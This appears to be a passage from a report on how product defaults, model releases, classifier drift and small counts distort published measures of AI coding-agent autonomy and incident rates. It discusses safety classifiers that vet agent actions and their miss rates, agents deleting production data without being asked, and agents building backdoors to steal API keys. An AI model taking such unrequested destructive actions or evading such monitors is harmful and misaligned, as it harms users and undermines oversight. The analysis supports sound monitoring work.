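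They should also publish how many of each group's turns last longer than fixed lengths, such as 10, 30 and 60 minutes. Dividing these counts by the group's total turns gives rates, and outsiders can split changes in the overall rate with Kitagawa's formula. This requires no individual records or assumptions about the shape of the tail. In the dilution example, the 99.9th percentile falls by up to 13 minutes, but the count of turns over 45 minutes stays at 1,000, so readers can see that the long runs are still happening.

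## Product, model and measurement changes that look like changed behavior

An analyst can follow the same people, hold their tasks fixed, and still find that the agent does more on its own than it used to. This within-group change may not reflect any decision by the users. The company may have changed a default setting, released a new model, or updated the classifier that labels sessions.

On July 1, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that did not always wait for answers. When the agent asked a question, a 60-second timer started, after which the agent could continue without an answer (Alders, *Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic turned this off by default in version 2.1.200. Before then, a user who stepped away could return to find that the agent had worked for another twenty minutes. A turn normally ends when the agent asks a question, but the logs might show this as a single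 long turn. Turn durations would then rise even if users behaved as before.

### What a new default does to the auto-approve series

A much larger change came on August 14, when, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026), auto mode became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began in March as a preview on the Team plan and became available to all users on July 10. It became the default for cloud providers on September 25 and for every remaining plan, including Enterprise, on September 28, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*. The new default applies only where nobody has configured a starting mode.

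As of June, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. The other shares of sessions below are invented.

| Permission mode | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 65% | 15% |
| Auto mode | 10% | 70% |
| Bypass mode | 25% | 15% |

The auto-approve rate rises from 35% to 85% if "auto-approve" means that the user doesn't confirm each action, but falls from 25% to 15% if it means that nothing checks the actions. It falls because some bypass users accepted a one-time offer to switch to auto mode. Anthropic's February figures on "full auto-approve" predate auto mode, so they don't show which definition continues the series. Under either definition, a chart that runs through August mostly measures the rollout of auto mode.

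Manual mode also did not require approval for every command. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any code. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and has the classifier check the commands. When one of these users switches from manual to auto mode, the series shows less supervision, even though more of the agent's commands are checked.

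A better measure would count actions instead of sessions, and record who or what let each one run:

- a person, who approved that particular action
- a rule that someone had set in advance
- an automated check
- nobody

Anthropic already collects something similar in Cowork, where the telemetry records whether the settings, a script or the user decided on each tool call. The listed values don't include auto mode's classifier, which would need its own value.

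The measure also needs a fixed set of actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode lets the agent read files in its working directories without asking. If a new model reads twice as many files, the share of all actions that a person approved will fall, even if the person approves every edit and command as before. Counting only the actions that manual mode would ask about avoids this. The list should stay the same throughout the series, because Anthropic often changes the permission rules. In June, for example, a mode that automatically accepts file edits began asking before edits to files that can run code (Anthropic, 2026).

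Analysts should also record who chose the mode. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so their use of it is weak evidence of how much any of them trusts the agent. People who never change their settings appear to go from cautious to trusting when the default changes.

The permission modes recorded in the logs could mislead an analyst in two ways. Anthropic renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual" in version 2.1.200 but kept its settings value as `default`, so sessions with that value are now not in the product's default mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* also lists a bug, fixed in version 2.1.251, that made the first launch on a fresh install start in manual mode instead of auto mode. Until the fix, new users would have seemed more cautious than they were.

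### Using the staggered rollout

Between August 14 and September 24, subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans had the new default, while Enterprise customers and people using cloud providers did not. This makes it possible to estimate what the default did, using a method called difference-in-differences. The analyst measures how much a rate changed in each group and subtracts one change from the other:

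$$\text{effect} = (r_{D1} - r_{D0}) - (r_{C1} - r_{C0}),$$

where $D$ is the group that got the new default, $C$ is the comparison group, and 0 and 1 are the periods before and after the switch. The outcome must mean the same thing in every mode. One candidate is the share of sessions in which the agent worked for at least half an hour without any input from the user. With invented numbers:

| | Before | After | Change |
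|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 4.0% | 6.5% | +2.5 points |
| Enterprise and cloud providers | 5.0% | 5.8% | +0.8 points |
| Estimated effect of the default | | | +1.7 points |

Something other than the default, perhaps a better model, raised the comparison group's rate by 0.8 points. The method assumes that it also raised subscribers' rate by the same amount, and attributes only the remaining 1.7 points to the default.

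The 1.7-point figure is the effect of changing the default, including for people who ignored the change. Suppose the new default moved an extra 50% of subscribers' sessions into auto mode. If it affected long runs only by changing the mode, the effect on those sessions was $1.7 / 0.5 = 3.4$ points.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the switch both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. But subscribers' and Enterprise customers' rates could easily have diverged anyway. For instance, students come back in late August, and individual plans may attract beginners faster than companies do. Restricting the analysis to accounts active before the switch excludes newcomers, but it doesn't remove differences in how existing users were changing.

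An analyst can compare the two groups over several earlier periods of the same length. If subscribers' rate had typically risen 0.5 points more than the comparison group's, the estimate of 1.7 should probably be closer to 1.2. Parallel trends before August would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that they would have stayed parallel.

The estimate also assumes that, without the switch, both groups would have grown by the same number of percentage points. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, subscribers would have reached 4.64% without the switch, and the effect would be about 1.9 points.

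Other changes to the product are a more specific threat:

- On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra usage, so the "before" period should end by August 6.
- From August 17, Claude Code automatically resumed sessions when a usage limit on a Claude subscription reset. This probably produced more long unattended runs among subscribers, so it would inflate the estimate.
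- On August 19, Anthropic updated the classifier's settings on the cloud providers, which changed auto mode for some of the comparison group.
- On August 26, it added a tip to permission prompts that let people switch to auto mode with one keystroke. If the tip moved many people in the comparison group, the estimate would be too low.

The later switch is harder to study because the release that made auto mode the default for Enterprise customers on September 28 also made Claude Sonnet 5.5 the default Sonnet model on Anthropic's API. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the two effects. Subscribers could now act as the comparison group, since they were already in auto mode and only their model changed. But if they were still getting used to auto mode, their long runs would have kept increasing, and subtracting that increase would make auto mode's effect on Enterprise customers look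 too small.

People who had pinned a permission mode are a poor comparison group, even though they were on the same plans and the switch changed nothing for them. Before August, users without a pinned mode could gradually move to auto mode on their own, and many presumably would have continued to do so, while people who had pinned manual approval had chosen not to. If the share of long runs among those who pinned manual approval stayed at 3%, using them as the comparison would give an effect of 2.5 points instead of 1.7, because the estimate would include drift that would have happened anyway. Some people may also have pinned manual mode after Anthropic announced the switch on August 7 because they disliked it. Grouping people by their settings before the announcement fixes this last problem, but not the difference in drift.

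Customers that collect their own usage data can do little of this retroactively. Anthropic added the user's plan and provider to Claude Code's exported telemetry on November 3, more than a month after the default had reached everyone.

### Comparing people who chose different modes

Anthropic announced the switch with data from before it, when people were still choosing auto mode for themselves. Among Team and Enterprise adopters, it reported, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, and it presented this as a benefit of removing interruptions. The gap combines two things:

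$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of auto mode on its adopters} + \text{gap that would have existed anyway}.$$

If people who adopt auto mode ship five pull requests a week and other users ship four, auto mode might have raised the adopters' output from four to five. Or the adopters might have shipped five all along, and turned on auto mode because permission prompts most annoy people who produce a lot of code. Comparing adopters' output before and after they turned it on would rule out a permanent difference like this, but not the possibility that people turn on auto mode when they start a big project and would have shipped more that month anyway.

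Anthropic's data on harm from real use were filtered in more ways. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

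The type of work could explain much of this gap. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and its announcement advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users already worked that way in the spring, a larger share of manual sessions than of auto mode sessions would have involved systems where a mistake does serious damage. Manual approval could then have the higher rate of serious harm even if it prevented more mistakes than auto mode would have on the same work.

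Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 200 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 600 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about 13 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 14 in auto mode. The ranking reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Longer sessions with more actions offer more chances for a flag, so a higher flag rate in auto mode is plausible, though the difference may be much smaller than in this example. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the flag rate for each mode.

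The switch also makes these figures hard to compare over time. Suppose the mode has no effect on harm, 80% of flagged sessions used to be manual, and a representative three quarters of those manual sessions move to auto mode. Auto mode's rate would rise from 2.4% to $(20 \times 2.4 + 60 \times 6.3)/80 = 5.3\%$. Auto mode would seem twice as dangerous as before, only because it had taken over riskier work.

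### The experiment with paid testers

Anthropic also ran a controlled study, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own mode. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
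|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Riskier work or less careful users can't explain this gap, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The result suggests that the automated check outperforms a person clicking through prompts, and it is much better evidence for this than the comparison of flagged sessions.

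The result may not fully apply to real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so approving a bad command would not have harmed them. But they knew the vendor was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The study also tests only the reaction to a dangerous command, not how often such commands come up. People who use auto mode may give the agent longer and more ambitious jobs, with more opportunities for something to go wrong.

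Anthropic added that testers became worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't measure whether the same people lost concentration.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the vendor decided when to show the command, which Anthropic does not explain. Testers who read every prompt carefully get through fewer prompts and may never reach the fiftieth, so the catch rate could fall even if no tester became less attentive. Suppose careful testers always catch 25% of dangerous commands and careless ones always catch 5%. If 60% of those tested early are careful, the early rate is $0.6 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 5 = 17\%$. If only careless testers get past 50 prompts, the later rate is 5%.

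Fatigue is probably still part of the explanation. To measure its effect, the vendor could randomly choose in advance when each tester sees the dangerous prompt, and make sure everyone sees enough prompts to reach it. Testing each person several times would let the vendor compare people with themselves, but anyone who noticed the first dangerous command might be on guard for the next.

### Does smooth growth rule out better models?

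New models can also change what the same users do, or seem to do. Anthropic doubted that better models alone explained why Claude Code's longest turns grew longer, because their length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each release.

That reasoning assumes that everyone starts using a new model at once and immediately gives it longer jobs. Suppose instead that the 99.9th percentile is always 25 minutes (the October level) with an old model and 45 minutes (the January level) with a new one, and that people move over gradually. With the power-law exponent of 2 used earlier for the longest turns, the overall percentile when a share $a$ of turns use the new model is

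$$q = \sqrt{(1-a) \times 25^2 + a \times 45^2}.$$

| Share of turns on the new model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile (minutes) | 25 | 31 | 36 | 41 | 45 |

If the move to the new model took three months, the chart would show a smooth rise with no jump at the release, even though the model was the only cause. People may also need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

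How quickly people switch to a new model depends partly on the product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Claude Code immediately moved Pro and Max users who had saved the previous version to the new one. On the Team and Enterprise plans, it moved them only after their organization allowed the new model. A release like that could make use of the new model jump among individual subscribers but rise gradually among companies.

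The seven-day rolling average in Anthropic's chart also spreads any jump over a week. A sudden jump of 20 minutes would still appear as a steep ramp on a chart covering more than three months, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. A 3-minute jump would add about 0.4 minutes a day for one week, on top of an average rise of about 0.2 minutes a day, and ordinary week-to-week variation could easily mask that.

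So Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, since the product was improving daily and its users were changing, but the smoothness is weak evidence for it. A jump would not have proved that capability was responsible either, because a release also brings in new users and often coincides with other product changes.

A better test would line up each user's data by the day that user first ran the new model. If capability matters, long turns should become more common around that day, whenever it falls. Users who choose to switch may do so because they have a big job waiting, so the cleanest cases are users whom the product switched automatically. The November release would allow a difference-in-differences comparison between subscribers who moved at once and companies that moved later.

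### When the labels change

Many published figures on agents, including those for risk, autonomy, expertise and success, depend on labels that a language model assigns. If a company upgrades that model or rewrites its instructions, the figures can change even if usage stays the same, an effect called classifier drift.

The effect depends on the classifier's errors. Suppose a person is involved in a share $p$ of tool calls. If the classifier recognizes a share $h$ of these correctly, and wrongly sees a person in a share $f$ of the rest, the measured share is

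$$m = p\,h + (1 - p)\,f.$$

If people are involved in 60% of tool calls, and the old classifier correctly flags 98% of those calls ($h = 98\%$) and wrongly flags 30% of the others ($f = 30\%$), the measured share would be 70.8%. With a new version that lowers $f$ to 10%, it would be 62.8%. Human involvement would seem to fall by 8 points because the classifier had improved.

Anthropic estimates that a human was in the loop for 73% of tool calls. In a manual check, it found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats the 73% as an upper bound. A more accurate classifier would probably give a lower number, which readers could mistake for a decline in oversight.

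The remedy is to label a fixed sample with both versions. In the example, suppose the company reports 70.8% in one year, using the old classifier, and 60.0% in the next, using the new one:

1. Keep a random sample of tool calls from the first year.
2. Label it again with the new classifier, which gives 62.8%.
3. Subtract the old result from the new one. The difference of −8.0 points comes from the labels.
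4. Compare the two years using the new labels only. The remaining −2.8 points reflect a change in usage.

If the company also labels the second year's sample with the old classifier, it gets a slightly different split, with −8.6 points from the labels and −2.2 from usage. The old classifier mislabels more of the calls in which nobody is involved, and those calls have become more common. As with Kitagawa's formula, the company can average the two splits or report both.

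A fairly small sample is enough, because both versions label the same calls. If the new classifier differs from the old one only by correcting 8% of the labels, a sample of 10,000 independent calls gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference. With a separate sample for each version, it would be about 0.7 points. But the company has to make this comparison before it retires the old model or deletes the old data. If privacy rules prevent it from keeping transcripts, it can run both versions on live traffic for a few weeks.

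Relabeling measures how much two versions of a classifier disagree, but it can't determine which one is right. It also can't detect when a classifier stays the same but becomes less accurate as usage changes. For example, a classifier that judges expertise well from programmers' prompts may do worse with prompts from lawyers and sales managers. To detect this, people need to check a sample of labels from each period and each large group of users. Anthropic says privacy constraints prevent it from manually inspecting the underlying data in its study, so it would need to use sessions from volunteers or its own staff for this check.

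Auto mode's classifier can drift too, but its decisions also affect what the agent does. At Gusto, another customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included an action the classifier blocked. If that share rose, the agent might be attempting riskier things, or Anthropic might have made the classifier stricter. Anthropic did strengthen it after tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, which then ran the new version on test cases Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the cases the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Running both versions on the same ordinary actions would show how much of a rise in blocked actions came from the classifier.

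## What decomposition can and cannot tell a safety monitor

Suppose a company counts the serious incidents its coding agent causes, such as a deleted production database or a leaked password. New users have 4 incidents per 100,000 sessions and experienced users have 1. A wave of signups then quadruples new users' sessions:

| | Sessions, before | Incidents, before | Sessions, after | Incidents, after |
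|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 1 million | 40 | 4 million | 160 |
| Experienced users | 1 million | 10 | 1 million | 10 |
| All users | 2 million | 50 | 5 million | 170 |

The overall rate rises from 2.5 to 3.4 per 100,000 sessions. Neither group's rate has changed, so the whole increase is a composition effect. There are still 120 more incidents than before, even though an analyst could truthfully describe the rise as "only composition". Losing a database harms a user just as much when the rate for similar users hasn't changed.

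Of the 120 additional incidents, the 3 million extra sessions would have produced 75 at the old rate of 2.5 per 100,000 sessions. The other 45 come from the higher rate. A chart of the rate leaves out the 75, but the staff who investigate incidents and restore lost data now have 3.4 times as much work.

### What each diagnosis suggests doing

Finding a composition effect helps the company decide where to look. New users account for 160 of the 170 incidents, and if their rate fell to that of experienced users, the total would drop back to 50. The company could restrict what the agent can do in a person's first 50 sessions, or have it make a backup before any destructive command. Rolling back the latest model would probably do little, since nothing suggests that the model caused the rise.

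The company also needs to know why new users have more incidents. If they are inexperienced, their incident rate should fall as they learn, and most of the problem will pass once growth slows. If the product is attracting people who can't recognize a dangerous command, the rate may stay high, and the company could slow its expansion into that market until the product is safer for these users.

If the change were within groups, engineers would instead check what changed in the model, the product and people's tasks around that time, and might undo a recent release. If usage had grown with no change in any rate or in the mix, the main need would be more capacity to respond.

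Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a similar link between diagnosis and response. They estimate exposure (the opportunity for harm, such as the number of sessions) separately from harm per unit of exposure, and sort the results into four categories:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
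| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

In the example, the product as a whole is "escalating", but new users on their own are "mitigating" because their sessions quadrupled while their rate stayed flat. Mengesha and colleagues interpret "mitigating" as a sign that safeguards are working, yet new users produced all 120 extra incidents. The researchers' fuller method, which allows for uncertainty, treats flat trends as unclassifiable, a safer label here. In either version, the category depends on how the analyst defines the groups.

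### Rising risk behind a falling average

An influx of low-risk users can hide a growing danger. Suppose a small group of people use the agent on live production systems, and their incident rate doubles while millions of safer sessions join the total:

| | Sessions, before | Incidents per 100,000, before | Sessions, after | Incidents per 100,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production systems | 100,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 40 |
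| Everything else | 1.9 million | 1 | 4.9 million | 1 |
| All sessions | 2 million | 1.95 | 5 million | 1.78 |

The overall rate falls by 9%, but when standardized to the first period's shares, it rises from 1.95 to 2.95. The company can calculate the standardized rate only if it records which sessions involve production systems. If it splits its data only by tenure, these sessions may be spread too thinly across new and experienced users for anyone to notice them. A safety monitor therefore needs to define some groups by how much damage a mistake could do.

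*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, found that AI usage was rising substantially faster than incidents, which suggests a falling incident rate. However, its usage index consists mostly of consumer measures, while its main concern is agents and business use. Growth in casual chat could lower the ratio of incidents to usage even if agents were becoming more dangerous. The report acknowledges the mismatch, and also that it has only three annual data points and counts near misses together with actual harm.

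*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a real risk trend with a breakdown by topic. It measures "disempowerment potential", the potential for a chat assistant to distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from December 2025, this potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of usage. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of the risk faced by the most exposed users.

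A low rate can also mean many conversations. The most common severe form, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The six topics with the highest rates grew as a share of the sample, and the rates within those topics also rose. The shift toward these topics therefore can't explain the whole increase.

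A change in who gave ratings could still explain the increase in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and another 600 are complaints about ordinary errors. If better models halve the complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 7.1%, even though the number is still 50. The researchers raised this possibility and did not attribute the increase to any single cause. They had to rely on rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai data for only a limited time.

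### What ten incidents can show

Serious incidents are rare, so chance strongly affects their counts. If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For 10 observed incidents, McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.80 to 18.39 for the true average. The chance of seeing 10 or more incidents is 2.5% if the true average is 4.80, as is the chance of seeing 10 or fewer if it is 18.39.

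The opening example treated every rate as known. If a company had estimated the rates from those counts, it could not be sure that the rise came only from a change in the mix of users. Experienced users had 10 incidents in each period, which is compatible with their true rate having more than doubled or fallen by more than half. New users' rate could have risen by about 40%. Even the rise in the overall rate could be noise, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 0.99 to 1.86, which just includes 1.

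Dividing users into finer groups makes increases harder to detect. Suppose incidents double from 50 to 100 with no change in usage. Chance would almost never produce a rise that large. But if the company divides users into ten groups with 5 incidents each, and each group's count doubles to 10, no group shows a statistically significant change. In a group that starts with 10 incidents, the next count would have to reach 23 before a standard test at the 5% level detected an increase.

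A group with no incidents isn't necessarily safe either. The interval for a count of zero goes up to 3.69 incidents, so a group with none in 100,000 sessions could have nearly the same true rate as the new users in the example.

These intervals are too narrow if incidents come in clusters. One attacker might cause six of the ten, or one faulty update might affect several customers at once. Resampling whole users, as for auto-approve rates, helps with the first problem, but ten incidents may come from too few users for that to work well.

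Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a company tests 20 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one even when nothing has changed. With monthly tests, the company should expect about one false alarm a month.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a group with 10 incidents in one period would then need 30 in the next to trigger an alarm, so an agent could become twice as dangerous for that group without triggering one. It is better to choose a few high-risk groups in advance and test those at the usual threshold. The company can investigate an unexpected rise in any other group and check the next period's data.

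Near misses can help a safety monitor because they are more common than harmful incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have caused harm but did not. A monitor should still count the two separately, since a better safeguard can turn harmful incidents into near misses, and the near-miss count would then rise because the agent had become safer.

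Ten incidents are also few enough for investigators to read about every one. If seven involved the same database tool, the company would have good reason to examine that tool, even if the confidence interval around the rate were wide.

### The public API sample

Anthropic's February 2026 study provides some of the broadest published data on the risks of agents' actions. Of the 998,481 public API tool calls it sampled, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73%, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

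That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic did not report how many of them had no human involved, which is the most important figure for safety. About 270,000 calls appeared to have no human involved, and these could include anywhere from none to all of the irreversible actions.

With nearly a million calls, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points. Errors in Claude's labels could matter far more. If Claude wrongly labeled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8% of actions labeled irreversible.

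Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound, but it could also be too low, because a customer's staff might later review an agent's work in a system Anthropic can't see.

If Anthropic repeated the study, it could break down a change in risk by domain. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Suppose 0.2% of actions in software and 1.4% of actions elsewhere are irreversible, which gives an overall rate of about 0.8%. If software's share of tool calls fell to 30%, the overall rate would rise to about 1.0% without any domain becoming riskier.

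Anthropic could not split the change between newcomers and existing users, because the API data don't show how long someone has been a user. Unlinked sessions can also hide danger. An agent that reads a customer list, writes a file and sends an email might be leaking private data, even though each step looks routine on its own.

To protect privacy, Anthropic excludes clusters of similar actions that have too few tool calls or customers, so a dangerous new use would not show up in the data at first. If the minimum were ten customers, a risky practice that spread from nine customers to eleven would appear suddenly, although it had grown only slightly.

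The cluster with the highest published risk score, 6.0 out of 10, involved agents building hidden backdoors to steal API keys. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters are security evaluations, but its labels don't distinguish them from real use. The average risk score would therefore rise if companies tested their agents more thoroughly.

The sample also covers a single provider. If Anthropic tightened its safeguards and some attackers switched to another company's model, the risk on Anthropic's API would fall while the total risk across providers stayed the same.

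### Returning accounts and automated jobs

Tenure groups are accurate only if each new account belongs to a new person. OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its usage policy. CP24 (2026) reported that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that the owner had used a second account despite the company's system for detecting banned users who return. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the owner's name became public.

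In the opening example, suppose the company banned the people behind four of the experienced users' ten incidents, and they returned under new accounts and caused four more. In the second period, experienced users would have 6 incidents and new users 164. Experienced users' rate would appear to fall by 40%, while new users' rate would rise only from 4.0 to 4.1. The total would still be 170, but an analyst looking only at the group rates might conclude that the bans had worked. The total is more reliable here than the group rates because it doesn't depend on identifying anyone.

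A company can look for returning users through payment details, devices or network addresses. This means collecting and keeping more personal data, and it can wrongly link household members who share a computer. Better detection would also make repeat offenders seem more common. Reports should therefore list suspected returners separately and give the date of any change in how the company detects them.

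Some sessions have no person to assign to a cohort, such as when a scheduled job runs an agent every night or one agent starts another. On an API, a single customer's account may serve thousands of people whom the AI company can't tell apart. Counting that customer as one experienced user would hide the differences among those people.

Automated jobs can also distort the rate. If a few customers add 3 million routine sessions to the second period and these cause only 6 incidents, the overall rate falls from 3.4 to 2.2 per 100,000. This is lower than the rate before the new users arrived, even though none of those users has become safer.

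The company should report such sessions separately and group them by customer or deployment age. It should also show how many customers they come from, since one customer's script change could move the whole group's rate.

### A reporting template

The following report uses the opening example and assumes that people who first appeared in the second period ran 3.5 million of the new users' 4 million sessions. Rates are per 100,000 sessions, with 95% Poisson intervals in parentheses.

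| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2 million | 5 million |
| Serious incidents | 50 | 170 |
| Aggregate rate | 2.5 (1.9–3.3) | 3.4 (2.9–4.0) |
| Standardized rate, first-period shares | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Experienced users | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
| New users | 4.0 (2.9–5.4) | 4.0 (3.4–4.7) |
| New users who are entrants | – | 4.0 (3.4–4.7) |
| New users also present earlier | – | 4.0 (2.4–6.2) |

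The report should give the number of sessions, users and incidents behind every rate, so that outsiders can redo the calculation with different weights. Entrants need their own line because they have no earlier rate. High-risk uses, such as work on production systems, and sessions with no human user also need their own lines. If a group is too small to publish, the company should merge it with another one. Leaving a single cell blank doesn't protect privacy, because readers can find the missing number by subtracting the others from the total.

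A log of changes should accompany the table. It should include:

- model releases, new default settings and changes in price or availability
- changes in the definition of a serious incident
- changes in how the company finds incidents, including new versions of a classifier, whose drift could look like a change in risk
- changes in how it identifies returning users

The company should count each incident in the period when it happened and warn that recent figures are incomplete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that reports can lag behind events by days to months, and corrects its data with a model of that delay. If the company had learned of only 70% of the second period's incidents, it would report 119 instead of 170. The rate would be 2.4, so a real increase would look like a small decline.

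The report should also explain how each incident came to light. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from three entries that each summarized many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A company that discloses such figures for the first time could easily appear to have caused a sudden surge in harm.

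### What incident-reporting laws ask for

California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. California's deadline is 15 days after discovery, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

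Both states' reporting forms must include the same four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short, plain description
4. whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

Neither list includes the number of sessions or users, or any breakdown by tenure, signup date or type of use. The fourth item would let officials separate incidents inside AI companies from incidents among customers, but would give them only counts of each.

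Individual incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in California and New York, so outside researchers will depend on annual summaries. California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymized, aggregated report each year, with the first due on January 1, 2027. New York's reports start a year later. If California listed 12 incidents in one year and 24 in the next, readers could not tell from those counts alone whether agents had become more dangerous. If usage had tripled, incidents per use would have fallen by a third.

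The states may be able to do better without new laws. New York's office can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of advanced models, which could cover usage figures if developers supplied them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) identifies how to triage incident information as one of the design choices California faces in implementing its law. Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

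European rules leave a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that neither the Act nor the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies how to analyze the monitoring data. The authorities that receive incident reports have no mandate to combine or publish them.

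Changes in the law can break a series of incident counts. California's law did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, state recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) included broader incident reporting. If California adopts a wider definition of a reportable incident, the count will probably rise that year even if nothing else changes. Officials could avoid a false trend by separately reporting the incidents that meet the old definition for a year or two.

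The company disclosures that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected mainly described procedures. OpenAI described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff for safety incidents. The institute found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. Procedures like OpenAI's matter when something goes wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

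Regulators of self-driving cars have already faced this problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that US crash reports don't show how far each company's cars drove, so the counts can't be used to compare their safety. A study of Waymo's cars could calculate crash rates because it had mileage data for 7.14 million driverless miles. Waymo was involved in the study, so Lin and colleagues stress the need for transparent methods and independent replication. AI companies likewise hold the session counts that outsiders need, and an independent auditor could check those counts without publishing any user's records.
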